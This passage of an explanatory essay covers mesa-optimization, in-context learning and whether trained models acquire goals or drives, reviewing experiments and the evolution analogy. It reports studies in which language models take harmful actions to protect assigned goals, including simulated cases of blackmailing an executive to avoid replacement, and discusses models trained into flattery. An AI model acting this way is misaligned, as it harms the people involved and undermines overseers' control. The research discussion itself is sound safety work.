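Here $\theta$ is the transformer's weights, $n$ is the task, $t$ is the time step, $a_t$ is the action the original learner took, $o_t$ is what it observed and $h_{t-1}$ is the history before step $t$. Rewards are part of the history, but the loss depends only on how well the transformer predicts the recorded actions, whether those actions were good or bad.

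The original learner gets better during each history. To predict the learner's next action accurately, the transformer has to infer how skilled the learner is and what it would do after learning a little more. When the transformer acts in a new task, its own actions and their rewards fill the context. It predicts what a learner with this history would do next, takes that action, and so improves.

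Laskin and colleagues tested this on the following tasks. They compared it with RL², which they trained on up to a billion steps of direct interaction and used as an approximate upper limit.

| Task | What earns reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Pulling the levers that pay out most often, out of 10 | About as good as RL² on familiar tasks, better on unfamiliar ones |
| Dark Room | Reaching an invisible goal in a 9 × 9 grid | Matched RL² |
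| Dark Room (Hard) | Reaching an invisible goal in a 17 × 17 grid, rewarded only once | Matched RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Finding an invisible key, then an invisible door | Matched RL² |
| Watermaze | Finding a hidden platform in a 3D maze from images | Within 13% of RL² |

The most informative comparison is with Expert Distillation, a baseline that used the same method but trained only on histories from agents that had already finished learning. In most of the tasks, this transformer failed to explore or improve. When the researchers gave it a record of a mediocre policy, it stayed at roughly that level, whereas the transformer trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal. Only the training data differed, so the ability to improve must have come from the learning progress in the histories.

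The context also had to be long enough to include this progress. In-context learning began to appear when the context covered about one attempt at the task and became nearly optimal when it covered two to four.

### Following the reward or repeating a habit

The bandit experiment tests whether the transformer learned to prefer odd-numbered levers or to follow the payouts. The odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered levers were better 95% of the time in the test. An agent that had learned to prefer odd levers would do badly in the test, while an agent that followed the payouts would adapt. The setup resembles the maze with blue doors that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

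The transformer did nearly as well as the algorithm that had produced its training histories. RL², which researchers had trained directly on reward, did much worse. A likely reason is that a strong preference for odd levers raises reward during training, so RL² had an incentive to learn one. The source algorithm, Upper Confidence Bound or UCB, had no such preference to pass on. A common version of it always pulls the lever with the highest value of

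$$\bar r_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the lever's average payout so far, $n_a$ is how often the agent has pulled it and $t$ is the total number of pulls. The second term favours levers the agent knows little about. If lever A has paid out 6 times in 10 pulls and lever B once in 2, A scores 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and B scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08, so the algorithm tries B. The lever's number doesn't enter the formula. In this case, imitating a reward-seeking algorithm gave a more general tendency to follow reward than training on reward did.

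The speed of learning also came partly from the data. The transformer learned in fewer steps than the source algorithms, although the source algorithms eventually earned slightly more reward. Many of them ran parallel copies of an agent that learned from one another's experience. Each saved history followed one copy, so it showed faster progress than that copy could have made alone. In another experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth episode of a single agent's history, and the transformer again learned faster than the source algorithm.

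It is less clear how far the learning generalizes. Dark Key-to-Door has 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door positions, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer did almost perfectly on mostly unseen combinations. But with about 2,000 randomly chosen tasks, each key position and each door position would have come up roughly 25 times. The transformer could therefore have succeeded by recognizing two familiar positions, without a general method for solving new problems.

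These experiments measured behaviour and did not identify a reward-maximizing calculation inside the transformer. Its objective was still closer to a goal about the world than the regression network's, because its actions changed the rewards it received and it adapted when different actions were rewarded. The training loss did not favour higher reward, so training on the histories of a learner that tried to avoid reward should produce a transformer that learns to avoid it.

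### Later agents and their inner workings

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides later work into agents trained to predict actions, as in Algorithm Distillation, and agents trained directly by reinforcement learning.

Several results confirm that the training histories shape the learner. Zisman and colleagues created artificial learning histories by adding noise to an expert's actions and gradually reducing it. Kirsch and colleagues found that agents improved faster in new tasks if their training histories showed faster improvement. One of their agents, trained to control a simulated four-legged robot, could also learn to balance a pole on a cart. But at the time of the survey, researchers had demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning only in simulation, and entirely new video games remained difficult, especially without an expert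 demonstration to imitate.

The survey also offers a possible explanation for why agents from 2016 and the following years did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. They may have identified the most similar training task and acted as if they were in it. The same ambiguity arises in regression, where a network can either retrieve a stored rule or fit a new one. Later agents generalize better, but Moeini and colleagues say the reason is still unknown.

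The closest equivalent to the gradient-descent construction is a result by Wang and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one at DeepMind. They proved that a transformer with linear attention can carry out temporal difference learning, a standard method of estimating how much reward will follow from each situation. After a move from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the method updates the estimate $v(s)$ by

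$$v(s)\leftarrow v(s)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma v(s')-v(s)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose state A always leads to B with no reward, and B leads to a reward of 1 and then the end. With $\alpha=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and all estimates at 0, the first trip raises $v(B)$ to 0.5 and leaves $v(A)$ at 0. On the second trip $v(A)$ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, because A leads to a state that now seems valuable.

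Wang and colleagues also found that the weights in their construction emerged when they trained a transformer on many such problems. This is stronger evidence about the mechanism than the Algorithm Distillation results, but it concerns a narrower ability, because the transformer estimates the rewards of a fixed policy and doesn't choose actions.

Some researchers object that in-context reinforcement learning is unsurprising because developers explicitly train networks to imitate learners. Moeini and colleagues accept that this may be true of agents trained to predict actions. It isn't true of agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose training rewards good actions or accurate value estimates without specifying how the network should produce them. They conclude that the ability emerges in those agents, but add that nobody has fully explained how it does so in realistic networks.

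Practical limits also make this ability unlikely to appear in every trained transformer. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) notes that Algorithm Distillation can require thousands of reinforcement learning runs and that the ability to learn in context can fade with further training.

### Scored examples in language models

Pretraining text contains few complete records of trial and error, but a user can put one in a prompt. The user shows a language model several of its own answers with a score for each and asks for a better one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, relate this to REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an output more or less likely according to its reward:

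$$\Delta\theta=\frac{\eta}{N}\big[(r_1-b)\,g_1+\dots+(r_N-b)\,g_N\big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of $y_i$, one of $N$ outputs the model produced for the same prompt, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average score. The vector $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of $y_i$ with respect to the model's weights $\theta$. Outputs that score above the baseline become more likely.

Their construction adapts the one for regression. Each example is a single token $(y_i, r_i)$ that combines a vector for the output with its score. The key and query matrices pick out the score, and the value matrix picks out the output vector. If the query token has a 1 in its score slot, the dot product of query and key is just $r_i$, and a linear attention layer changes the query's vector $h$ to

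$$h+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i\,y_i$$

The layer therefore moves $h$ towards outputs in proportion to their scores. If two outputs score 0.2 and 0.8, and $\eta=1$, it adds 0.1 times the first vector and 0.4 times the second. Subtracting the average score of 0.5 first changes these coefficients to −0.15 and 0.15, which moves $h$ away from the worse output.

The second version is an exact REINFORCE step on $h$ only when the probability of an output depends on the plain dot product between $h$ and that output's vector, and the scores are centred so that they add up to zero. The gradient of $\log P(y_i\mid h)$ is then $y_i-\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the average output vector weighted by the model's current probabilities. Because the scores add up to zero, the $\bar y$ terms cancel and leave only the weighted sum of outputs. Without centring, or with an ordinary output layer, Kaneko and Baldwin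 claim only a structural analogy. Their proof also assumes a single linear layer. Like the regression construction, it shows that suitable weights exist, not that language models have them.

The researchers showed models eight scored outputs, ordered from worst to best, and asked for a higher-scoring one. They measured how much the prompt changed the log-probability of each output and how closely these changes followed the ranking by score. The table gives the rank correlations for two tasks, DROP (reading comprehension) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and the correlation between the examples' scores and the attention they received.

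| Model | DROP | GSM8K | Attention, average | Attention, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.71 |

When the researchers shuffled the scores, the correlations for these tasks fell to between −0.03 and 0.03. They take this as proof that the models respond to the numbers and not just to the quality of the examples. That follows if they calculated the correlations with the original scores, because a model that followed the numbers it was shown should still have a positive correlation with the shuffled scores. Another experiment supports their claim more directly. Erasing the activations at the score tokens weakened the effect, most of all near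 the layers where attention followed the scores most closely.

The evidence that the models perform policy gradient is weaker. Kaneko and Baldwin compared the prompt's effect with one explicit REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and found cosine similarities above 0.45 in every case. But both methods favour high-scoring outputs, so their effects would be similar even if they worked in different ways. The overlap that Dai and colleagues found between in-context learning and fine-tuning had the same problem.

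Another possible explanation is that the model is following the prompt's request for a higher score, which would lead it to favour the better examples whether or not it computes anything like a gradient. Asking for a lower score would help separate the two explanations, because the construction would still move towards high-scoring outputs, while a model that follows the instruction should move away from them.

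### Goals in the prompt and goals in the model

In these experiments, the goal comes from the context. Nothing suggests that the language model would try to raise its score if the context didn't include the scores and the request. A standing preference would be part of the model's weights and would affect its choices across many prompts that don't mention it.

The context can also supply a goal by introducing a character. If a prompt begins a story about a thief planning a burglary, a good continuation might have the thief look for the alarm. To predict this, a model has to represent the thief's goal, but it doesn't have to have that goal itself, and a prompt about a gardener will lead to different behaviour. Algorithm Distillation is a simple version of this, in which the transformer plays the part of a learner. The transformer earned real rewards through this imitation, which shows that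 playing a part can have real effects.

Post-training blurs the distinction, because it can make the helpful assistant the default character in every conversation. If that character consistently preferred some outcomes and acted on those preferences, they would in practice be standing preferences, even if they began as imitation. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a preference affects behaviour when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

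### Do stated preferences motivate language models?

When researchers ask a language model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, its choices often fit a single ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven models work harder for the outcomes they rank highly. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

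They first had each model choose between outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or saving 1,000 people from a particular country. The fitted rankings of outcomes predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models compared entries without seeing the promised outcome.

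| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. An appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models weren't already doing their best. Harmful consequences in the prompt made their work worse, so they didn't ignore consequences altogether. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

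This is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by that ranking as a person would be. The rankings may still affect some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models.

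The study does not establish what produced the rankings. In-context reinforcement learning is an unlikely explanation because the prompts contained no record of attempts and rewards to learn from. The "world-class" result would make sense if models imitate the kind of writer the prompt describes, but a model trained to follow instructions could respond the same way. Post-training may explain the poor work for harmful causes. Zhou and Ackerman chose those causes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them.

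### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for a goal in both a model's behaviour and its activations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. On average, 97.3% of its moves were optimal on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

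The model could also handle an intermediate goal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

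The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. The reconstructions were blurry but usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have been heading for the goal on an inaccurate map. Other probes predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. They predicted all of the next five moves in only a few percent of cases, which is still far above chance.

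To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. The model's move changed only when they replaced them in all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. This is weak causal evidence for an internal map, and it doesn't locate a separate representation of the goal that someone could change.

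The prompt gave the model the goal of reaching the square, but no reason to collect a key when there was no door. The researchers conjecture that the model was drawn to the key because it associates keys with progress in games, which would make this a habit learned in training that competes with the assigned goal. They didn't compare the model with a version that had no post-training, so the habit could have come from pretraining or post-training. In-context optimization isn't needed to explain the attraction to the key, because the model could see the whole grid and had nothing to learn by trial and error.

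### Harmful actions to protect an assigned goal

Safety researchers worry more about models that do harm to protect a goal. In some simulated tests, models have blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) studied such choices in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to create 252 conflicts in which the model could preserve its goal only by doing harm.

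They first had the model compare the goals with one another and the harms with one another, which gave each goal $i$ an importance $G_i$ and each harm $j$ a severity $H_j$. They then presented each conflict briefly, with one label for causing the harm and another for refusing, and modelled the log-odds of the harmful choice as

$$D_{ij}\approx\alpha+\beta_G G_i-\beta_H H_j$$

The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that were not used to fit it, compared with 23% for the goal's importance alone and 30% for the harm's severity alone. The model's choices thus partly follow a simple trade-off, in which the harmful choice becomes more likely as the goal becomes more important and less likely as the harm becomes more severe.

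These choices strongly predicted actions, unlike the outcome rankings in Zhou and Ackerman's study. When the researchers inserted the label for the harmful choice as the model's own answer, the model selected the harmful tool about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% when they inserted the refusal label. But this test is much easier than writing a better essay, because the model only has to act consistently with an answer it appears to have just given.

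Placing 94 of the conflicts in a fictional scenario, rather than presenting them in the short version, lowered the log-odds of harm by roughly 7 on average. According to the researchers' fitted line, a conflict with a 99.3% chance of a harmful choice in the short version would have only about a 12% chance in the fictional scenario. The next table shows the rates for these 94 conflicts by type of response and amount of information.

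| How the model encountered the conflict | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Story, choice between two labels | 37.5% |
| Story, answer in its own words | 47.8% |
| Story, answer as a tool call | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, conflict and harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, relevant messages open but harmful option not stated | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, model must find the messages itself | 2.8% |

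The rate in the last row is low largely because the model neither took the harmful action nor declined it in 84% of those runs. Among the remaining 16%, about one run in six ended in harm. A more capable model might find the relevant messages and reach the choice more often, so the 2.8% could understate the risk. The classification is also imperfect, since one of the researchers checked 30 of these runs and agreed with the automated judge on 25.

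The goals in this study came from the prompt, but the prompt included no instructions for weighing them against harm. How Qwen weighed them is the best candidate here for a standing preference, because it was fairly consistent across goals and harms, though its strength varied greatly with how the conflict was presented. Jaipersaud and Creager didn't test where it came from. Qwen may have learned it from human writing about similar dilemmas or from post-training, which often targets harmful behaviour. Testing the base model on the same conflicts would help separate these explanations. In-context reinforcement learning is again unlikely, because the model never received a reward that could teach it to repeat a harmful action.

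## Is this how evolution gave animals drives?

Training a transformer only partly resembles how evolution gave animals drives. Evolution selected animals for reproduction, and some ended up with brains that learn and drives, such as hunger, that steer the learning. The experiments on small transformers show that training can also produce an inner learner, but researchers have not found anything in it that works like a drive. Larger models might still acquire drives in some other way. People who compare training with evolution disagree about how informative the comparison is.

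### Selecting for one thing and getting another

Roughly speaking, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Most organisms don't try to achieve this or anything else. A plant, as Hubinger and colleagues describe it, only follows rules that worked for its ancestors. Humans have brains that search for ways to reach goals, so they can do things their ancestors never did, such as building computers. But few people care how common their genes become. On this account, evolution is the base optimizer and the brain is a mesa-optimizer with a different objective.

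The mismatch is possible because the outer process selects on results alone. Hubinger and colleagues write this as one maximization inside another, assuming that the mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy by its own standard:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights (or the genome, in the case of evolution), $\pi_\theta$ is the resulting policy, and $O_{\text{base}}$ and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ are the outer and inner objectives. The inner objective affects the outer choice only through behaviour, so two inner objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later, when nothing else can light the lamp. A system that maximizes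 button presses and one that maximizes light will both press the button as often as they can, so training that rewards light will score them equally.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called the evolutionary analogy "evocative" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they didn't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also hoped to replace the older term "optimization daemons", which came from discussions of humans and evolution and had anthropomorphic connotations. One case is enough to prove that selection by results can produce an optimizer with a different aim, but not to show how often this happens or whether gradient descent is likely to do it.

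### Why evolution produced proxies

Evolution could have produced animals that care directly about spreading their genes, but Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this would have required too much computation. Such an animal would have to work out that eating, cooperating and avoiding injury help its genes to spread. A child would avoid stubbing its toe only after realizing that the injury might slightly lower its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain is a proxy, an easier objective that usually serves the original one. A child that feels pain can learn to protect its toes without reasoning about reproduction.

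Proxies also take less information to specify. Early humans couldn't observe DNA or see how their actions affected their genetic fitness, so a drive to pursue fitness itself would have required their genes to supply a model of both. The senses detect food and injury directly, so a preference for food or against injury can be much simpler.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, make a similar case in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, but they didn't need to know that winter was coming. Planning for winter would take a far more sophisticated brain, and the squirrels' ancestors had to survive before any such brain existed. Similarly, a taste for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food and now leads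 people to sweets. They also mention beavers, which plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that people have silenced.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to produce proxies too, because it strengthens whatever mechanism improves behaviour soonest. Their main example is flattery, which training often rewarded in language models. They think the models acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter instead of a goal of helping. The training data couldn't separate the two, because an answer that helps usually earns the same reward as one that makes the user say it helped.

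Flattery is good evidence that training can reinforce the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that a model has a drive. A model could flatter users out of habit whenever the opportunity arises, without ever steering a conversation towards flattery. The rewards in this example also come from post-training, which the regression networks did not go through.

### What prediction leaves inside a network

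Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a more modest version of the analogy to argue against dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors. Reproduction shaped every human faculty, but people don't think about it while solving a mathematics problem. A monk can even use a brain that evolved for reproduction to choose celibacy. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly shaped language models without filling their calculations with thoughts about the next token.

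His evidence is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents quantities such as its position in the line as points on spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. The task is next-token prediction, but nobody could have guessed this mechanism from the training loss.

The regression networks support Alexander's point, because they fit a slope even though their training loss measured only the accuracy of their predictions. But his argument is about whether AI systems really think, and it can't settle whether they have goals. A fitted slope isn't a preference, and neither is a spiral that tracks the position in a line. If we can't infer a network's inner workings from its training objective, we can't infer from that objective that the network wants to predict well or wants anything else.

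Alexander also concedes that his simple analogy is "slightly off" because it compares different levels. In his fuller version, AI companies correspond to evolution because they design the learning algorithm. Next-token prediction corresponds to predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors.

### Which part of training resembles evolution?

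Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compared evolution with pretraining instead. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a system built-in knowledge before reinforcement learning improves it. But he was wary of comparing models with animals and said they are more like "ghosts". A zebra can run within minutes of its birth because evolution built in so much, whereas developers train language models to imitate what people have put on the internet.

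Patel objected that evolution mainly supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, rather than the knowledge itself, since the genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. Karpathy replied that during pretraining the network both absorbs knowledge and develops circuits for abilities such as in-context learning. He thought these circuits might run a small gradient-descent loop and mentioned the regression experiments as evidence, but he stressed that nobody knows. On this view, in-context learning is a counterpart to the learning algorithm that evolution built, but the network need not have acquired drives along with it.

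To see the difference between a learning algorithm and a drive, suppose a designer, rather than evolution, had made humans 100,000 years ago to spread their genes as widely as possible. The designer would give them a powerful learning algorithm so they could understand their surroundings. But knowing where food is wouldn't motivate them to get it, so the designer would also add innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar that grows stronger with hunger. A careful designer might foresee that people would explore the savannah, but would still be surprised when they explored video games indoors or took drugs to suppress their hunger.

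In this thought experiment, the designer corresponds to AI programmers, and learning over a lifetime corresponds to training. The thought experiment gives a reason to expect surprises even from systems with carefully designed rewards. Today, the closest thing to innate drives is the reward that developers use in post-training. That reward is normally outside the network and stops affecting it when training ends, whereas an animal keeps feeling hunger all its life.

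These versions of the analogy disagree about which part of an AI's development corresponds to what:

| Version | Evolution corresponds to | An individual's learning corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Gradient descent on the weights | Optimization inside the trained network |
| Astral Codex Ten, fuller version | AI companies' design work | Training on next-token prediction |
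| Karpathy | Pretraining | Later learning, in context or by reinforcement |
| Imaginary designer | Programmers' design work | Training |

In-context gradient descent corresponds to an animal's learning only if evolution corresponds to gradient descent or pretraining. If training corresponds to a lifetime, the trained network corresponds to an adult, and in-context learning is more like keeping something in mind for a few minutes. Karpathy likewise compares the contents of the prompt to working memory and the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago.

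### Why human learning outran evolution

Some people use the analogy to predict a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly grow much faster than training could directly produce, just as human abilities grew faster than evolution could directly produce. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this growth in human abilities had a special cause.

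In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes carry over. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, so each brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. Once humans could teach their children, some of this learning began to accumulate. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge would grow about 100,000 times faster than it could through genes. On Pope's account, human abilities grew rapidly because culture let people pass on what they learned, not because brains suddenly became much better at learning.

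To repeat this, developers would have to build an inner optimizer whose loss doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization power as the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Pope considers this a terrible plan even for someone who cares only about capabilities. He points to a well-known method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner computation and got about the same performance.

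Pope also disputes the usual example of a mismatch between inner and outer objectives, which treats modern humans as systems that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities. Every human brain, Pope argues, learns from scratch in the environment where it grows up, using its own rewards and prediction errors. A modern person who loves ice cream is therefore the product of a new training run on new data, rather than an old system facing unfamiliar inputs. Pope concludes that the difference between our values and genetic fitness is no evidence that a trained AI will pursue the wrong goals in new situations.

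In-context learning complicates Pope's argument. He says developers don't train AI with an outer optimizer that repeatedly starts an inner learner from scratch and then deletes it. But training on regression prompts works much like this, because each prompt produces a new in-context model that disappears with the prompt. However, even if every one of GPT-3's 96 layers took a gradient step at each of its 2,048 input positions, which nobody has shown, a full input would allow only about 200,000 steps, roughly 6,000 times fewer than Pope's estimate for a brain. At most 96 of those steps could build on one another in a single forward pass.

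A calculation by Patel seems to support the opposite conclusion, but it measures memory, not optimization. He estimated that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 stores 0.07 bits in its weights per token of pretraining but adds 320 kilobytes of activations per token of context, about 35 million times as much. Most of those activations are keys and values that the network keeps so that later tokens can attend to them, and it would store them even if it learned nothing from the examples.

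Training new models on the outputs of earlier ones may be the closest thing AI has to human culture. Pope agrees that this resembles cultural development and considers it riskier than other routes to rapid progress, because the feedback could move an AI's values away from human ones. He still expects a smaller jump than the human one, because AI developers aren't wasting a comparable amount of learning that they could start to use.

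Pope's case against expecting a sudden jump is strong, because he identifies what caused the human one and explains why AI development lacks that cause. His broader claim that we can learn nothing about AI goals from evolution is harder to defend. The narrower point from Hubinger and colleagues doesn't depend on the speed of brains or the effects of culture. Any process that selects on behaviour alone can leave the inner objective undetermined, and evolution is only one example.

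### Differences the defenders accept

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent and natural selection differ in important ways. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and that natural selection adds a few bits per generation. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each of billions of weights on every batch of text, so it can store far more information.

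Yudkowsky and Soares believe the narrow bottleneck helps explain why people can be real friends. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and a few genes that made them care about their friends were simpler than a complete guide to faking it. A model trained by gradient descent has room for the complete guide, so they don't expect gradient descent to produce genuine friendliness, even in an environment like the one where humans evolved.

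The training task is also different. A language model has been compared to someone shut in a box who has to predict conversations between aliens after studying trillions of examples. The model could learn to imitate friendly people without being friendly, just as it can continue a story about a thief without wanting to steal. Pretraining also doesn't show a model the consequences of its actions, because the text it learns from already exists.

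Another difference is how much reasoning fits into a single prediction. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, each with about four operations that must happen in order, so it computes each new token in roughly 500 sequential steps. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the language models of 2024 were enormous collections of fairly shallow patterns, with some deeper structures. They thought this was already less true of the models of 2025, which could also reason at length by writing out intermediate steps. They recommend using only narrow biological analogies, and using them carefully.

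Yudkowsky and Soares take these differences as reasons to expect AI systems to have stranger motives than ours, but the differences also weaken their argument from proxies. Evolution relied on a few general drives partly because the genome had no room for detailed instructions. A network with billions of adjustable weights can store many specific responses, so gradient descent is under less pressure to compress them into something like hunger. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that many shallow impulses may still point a powerful system in a bad direction. That is possible, but it differs from predicting an inner optimizer that pursues one coherent goal.

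### What evolution built and what the experiments found

An animal's drives are one part of a larger system. The table compares the main parts of that system with what researchers have found in transformers trained on regression and sequence prediction.

| What evolution built | What it does in an animal | What the transformer experiments show |
|---|---|---|
| A learning rule | Changes the brain in response to experience | A counterpart: the layers fit a temporary model to the prompt |
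| Drives that steer the learning | Make some outcomes, such as eating, matter more than others | No counterpart found: the fitting rule measures errors in the same way whatever the numbers represent |
| A body that acts | Changes what the animal experiences next | No counterpart: the prediction can't change the data in the prompt |

Finding a learning rule in a network doesn't establish or rule out the other parts. For example, networks that seek reward in context act on a simulated environment, but their training included rewards or records of learners pursuing them. A language model could acquire preferences in post-training whether or not any of its layers perform gradient descent. It could also have a very good in-context learning rule and no preferences, like the imaginary designer's humans before they were given drives.

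### A proxy that fails outside training

In one experiment, an inner objective fit the training data but then caused the network to make errors. The experiment used transformers that von Oswald and colleagues had trained to predict simple dynamical systems, where any two neighbouring observations form a valid input-target pair.

These transformers could also learn from regression prompts, which list an input, its target, another input, its target and so on, but they kept pairing every token with the next one. In the prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, the real examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the right slope is 2. The transformers also pair the first target with the second input, which adds the unrelated pair (2, 2). The least-squares slope for all three pairs is

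$$\frac{1\times2+2\times2+2\times4}{1^2+2^2+2^2}=\frac{14}{9}\approx1.56$$

This is the best answer by the inner objective and a poor one for the actual task:

| Slope | Total squared error, all neighbouring pairs | Total squared error, real examples only |
|---|---|---|
| 14/9 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |

If a query of 3 follows, it creates another mistaken pair, (4, 3). The slope falls to 26/25, and the prediction is 3.12 instead of 6.

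Longer prompts help, but they can't remove the problem. A list of $n$ examples contains $n-1$ mistaken pairs, so almost half of the pairs are wrong. In the experiment, the inputs were random and the rules didn't change the inputs' length. The mistaken pairs therefore tend to cancel in the numerator of the formula, while their squares still add up in the denominator. With enough examples, least squares on all the pairs approaches half of the true rule, and its squared error approaches a quarter of the error from always answering zero.

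As the prompt grew from a short one, the transformers' error rose briefly before it began to fall. Researchers have also observed this pattern in large language models and call it early ascent. To see how it can happen, suppose the prompt gives (1, 2) and then a query of −3, for which the right answer is −6. The mistaken pair (2, −3) outweighs the only correct one, so the slope becomes (2 − 6)/5 = −0.8 and the prediction is 2.4, which is further from −6 than zero is. As the prompt grows, the error falls because the correct pairs all fit the same rule and the mistaken ones don't.

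Von Oswald and colleagues found the same rise when they ran ordinary least squares on every neighbouring pair, so the pairing is a likely cause of the early rise in their transformers. Language models might show the rise for another reason, since nobody traced it to mistaken pairs there.

The researchers considerably reduced the error without changing the transformer's weights by training one extra token to separate the examples. A second trained token at the start of the prompt appeared to help further.

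The pairing rule is a proxy, much as a sweet tooth is. Treating neighbours as pairs led to accurate predictions throughout training, as sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food. When the circumstances changed, the rule stopped working, and the transformers still fitted a model competently but to the wrong data. This is a small version of the problem that worried Hubinger and colleagues, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective doesn't. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise present their transformers as a "concrete toy model" of mesa-optimization and say more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

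The failure is still an error of inference. The transformers treat the prompt as a sequence from a dynamical system, as every sequence in their training was, and a slope near 14/9 is reasonable on that assumption. The pairing rule is permanent because it is part of the weights, but that doesn't make it a drive. People who crave sugar look for it and may keep craving it after they learn that it harms them. The transformers don't choose their predictions to bring about more neighbouring pairs, and a token that marks where one example ends provided most of the remedy.

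The beaver that plugs a hole when it hears water is a harder case, because it also relies on a cue that usually works, and one could say that it merely infers a leak. But the beaver responds by changing the dam, whereas the transformer changes only the slope it uses for its next prediction.
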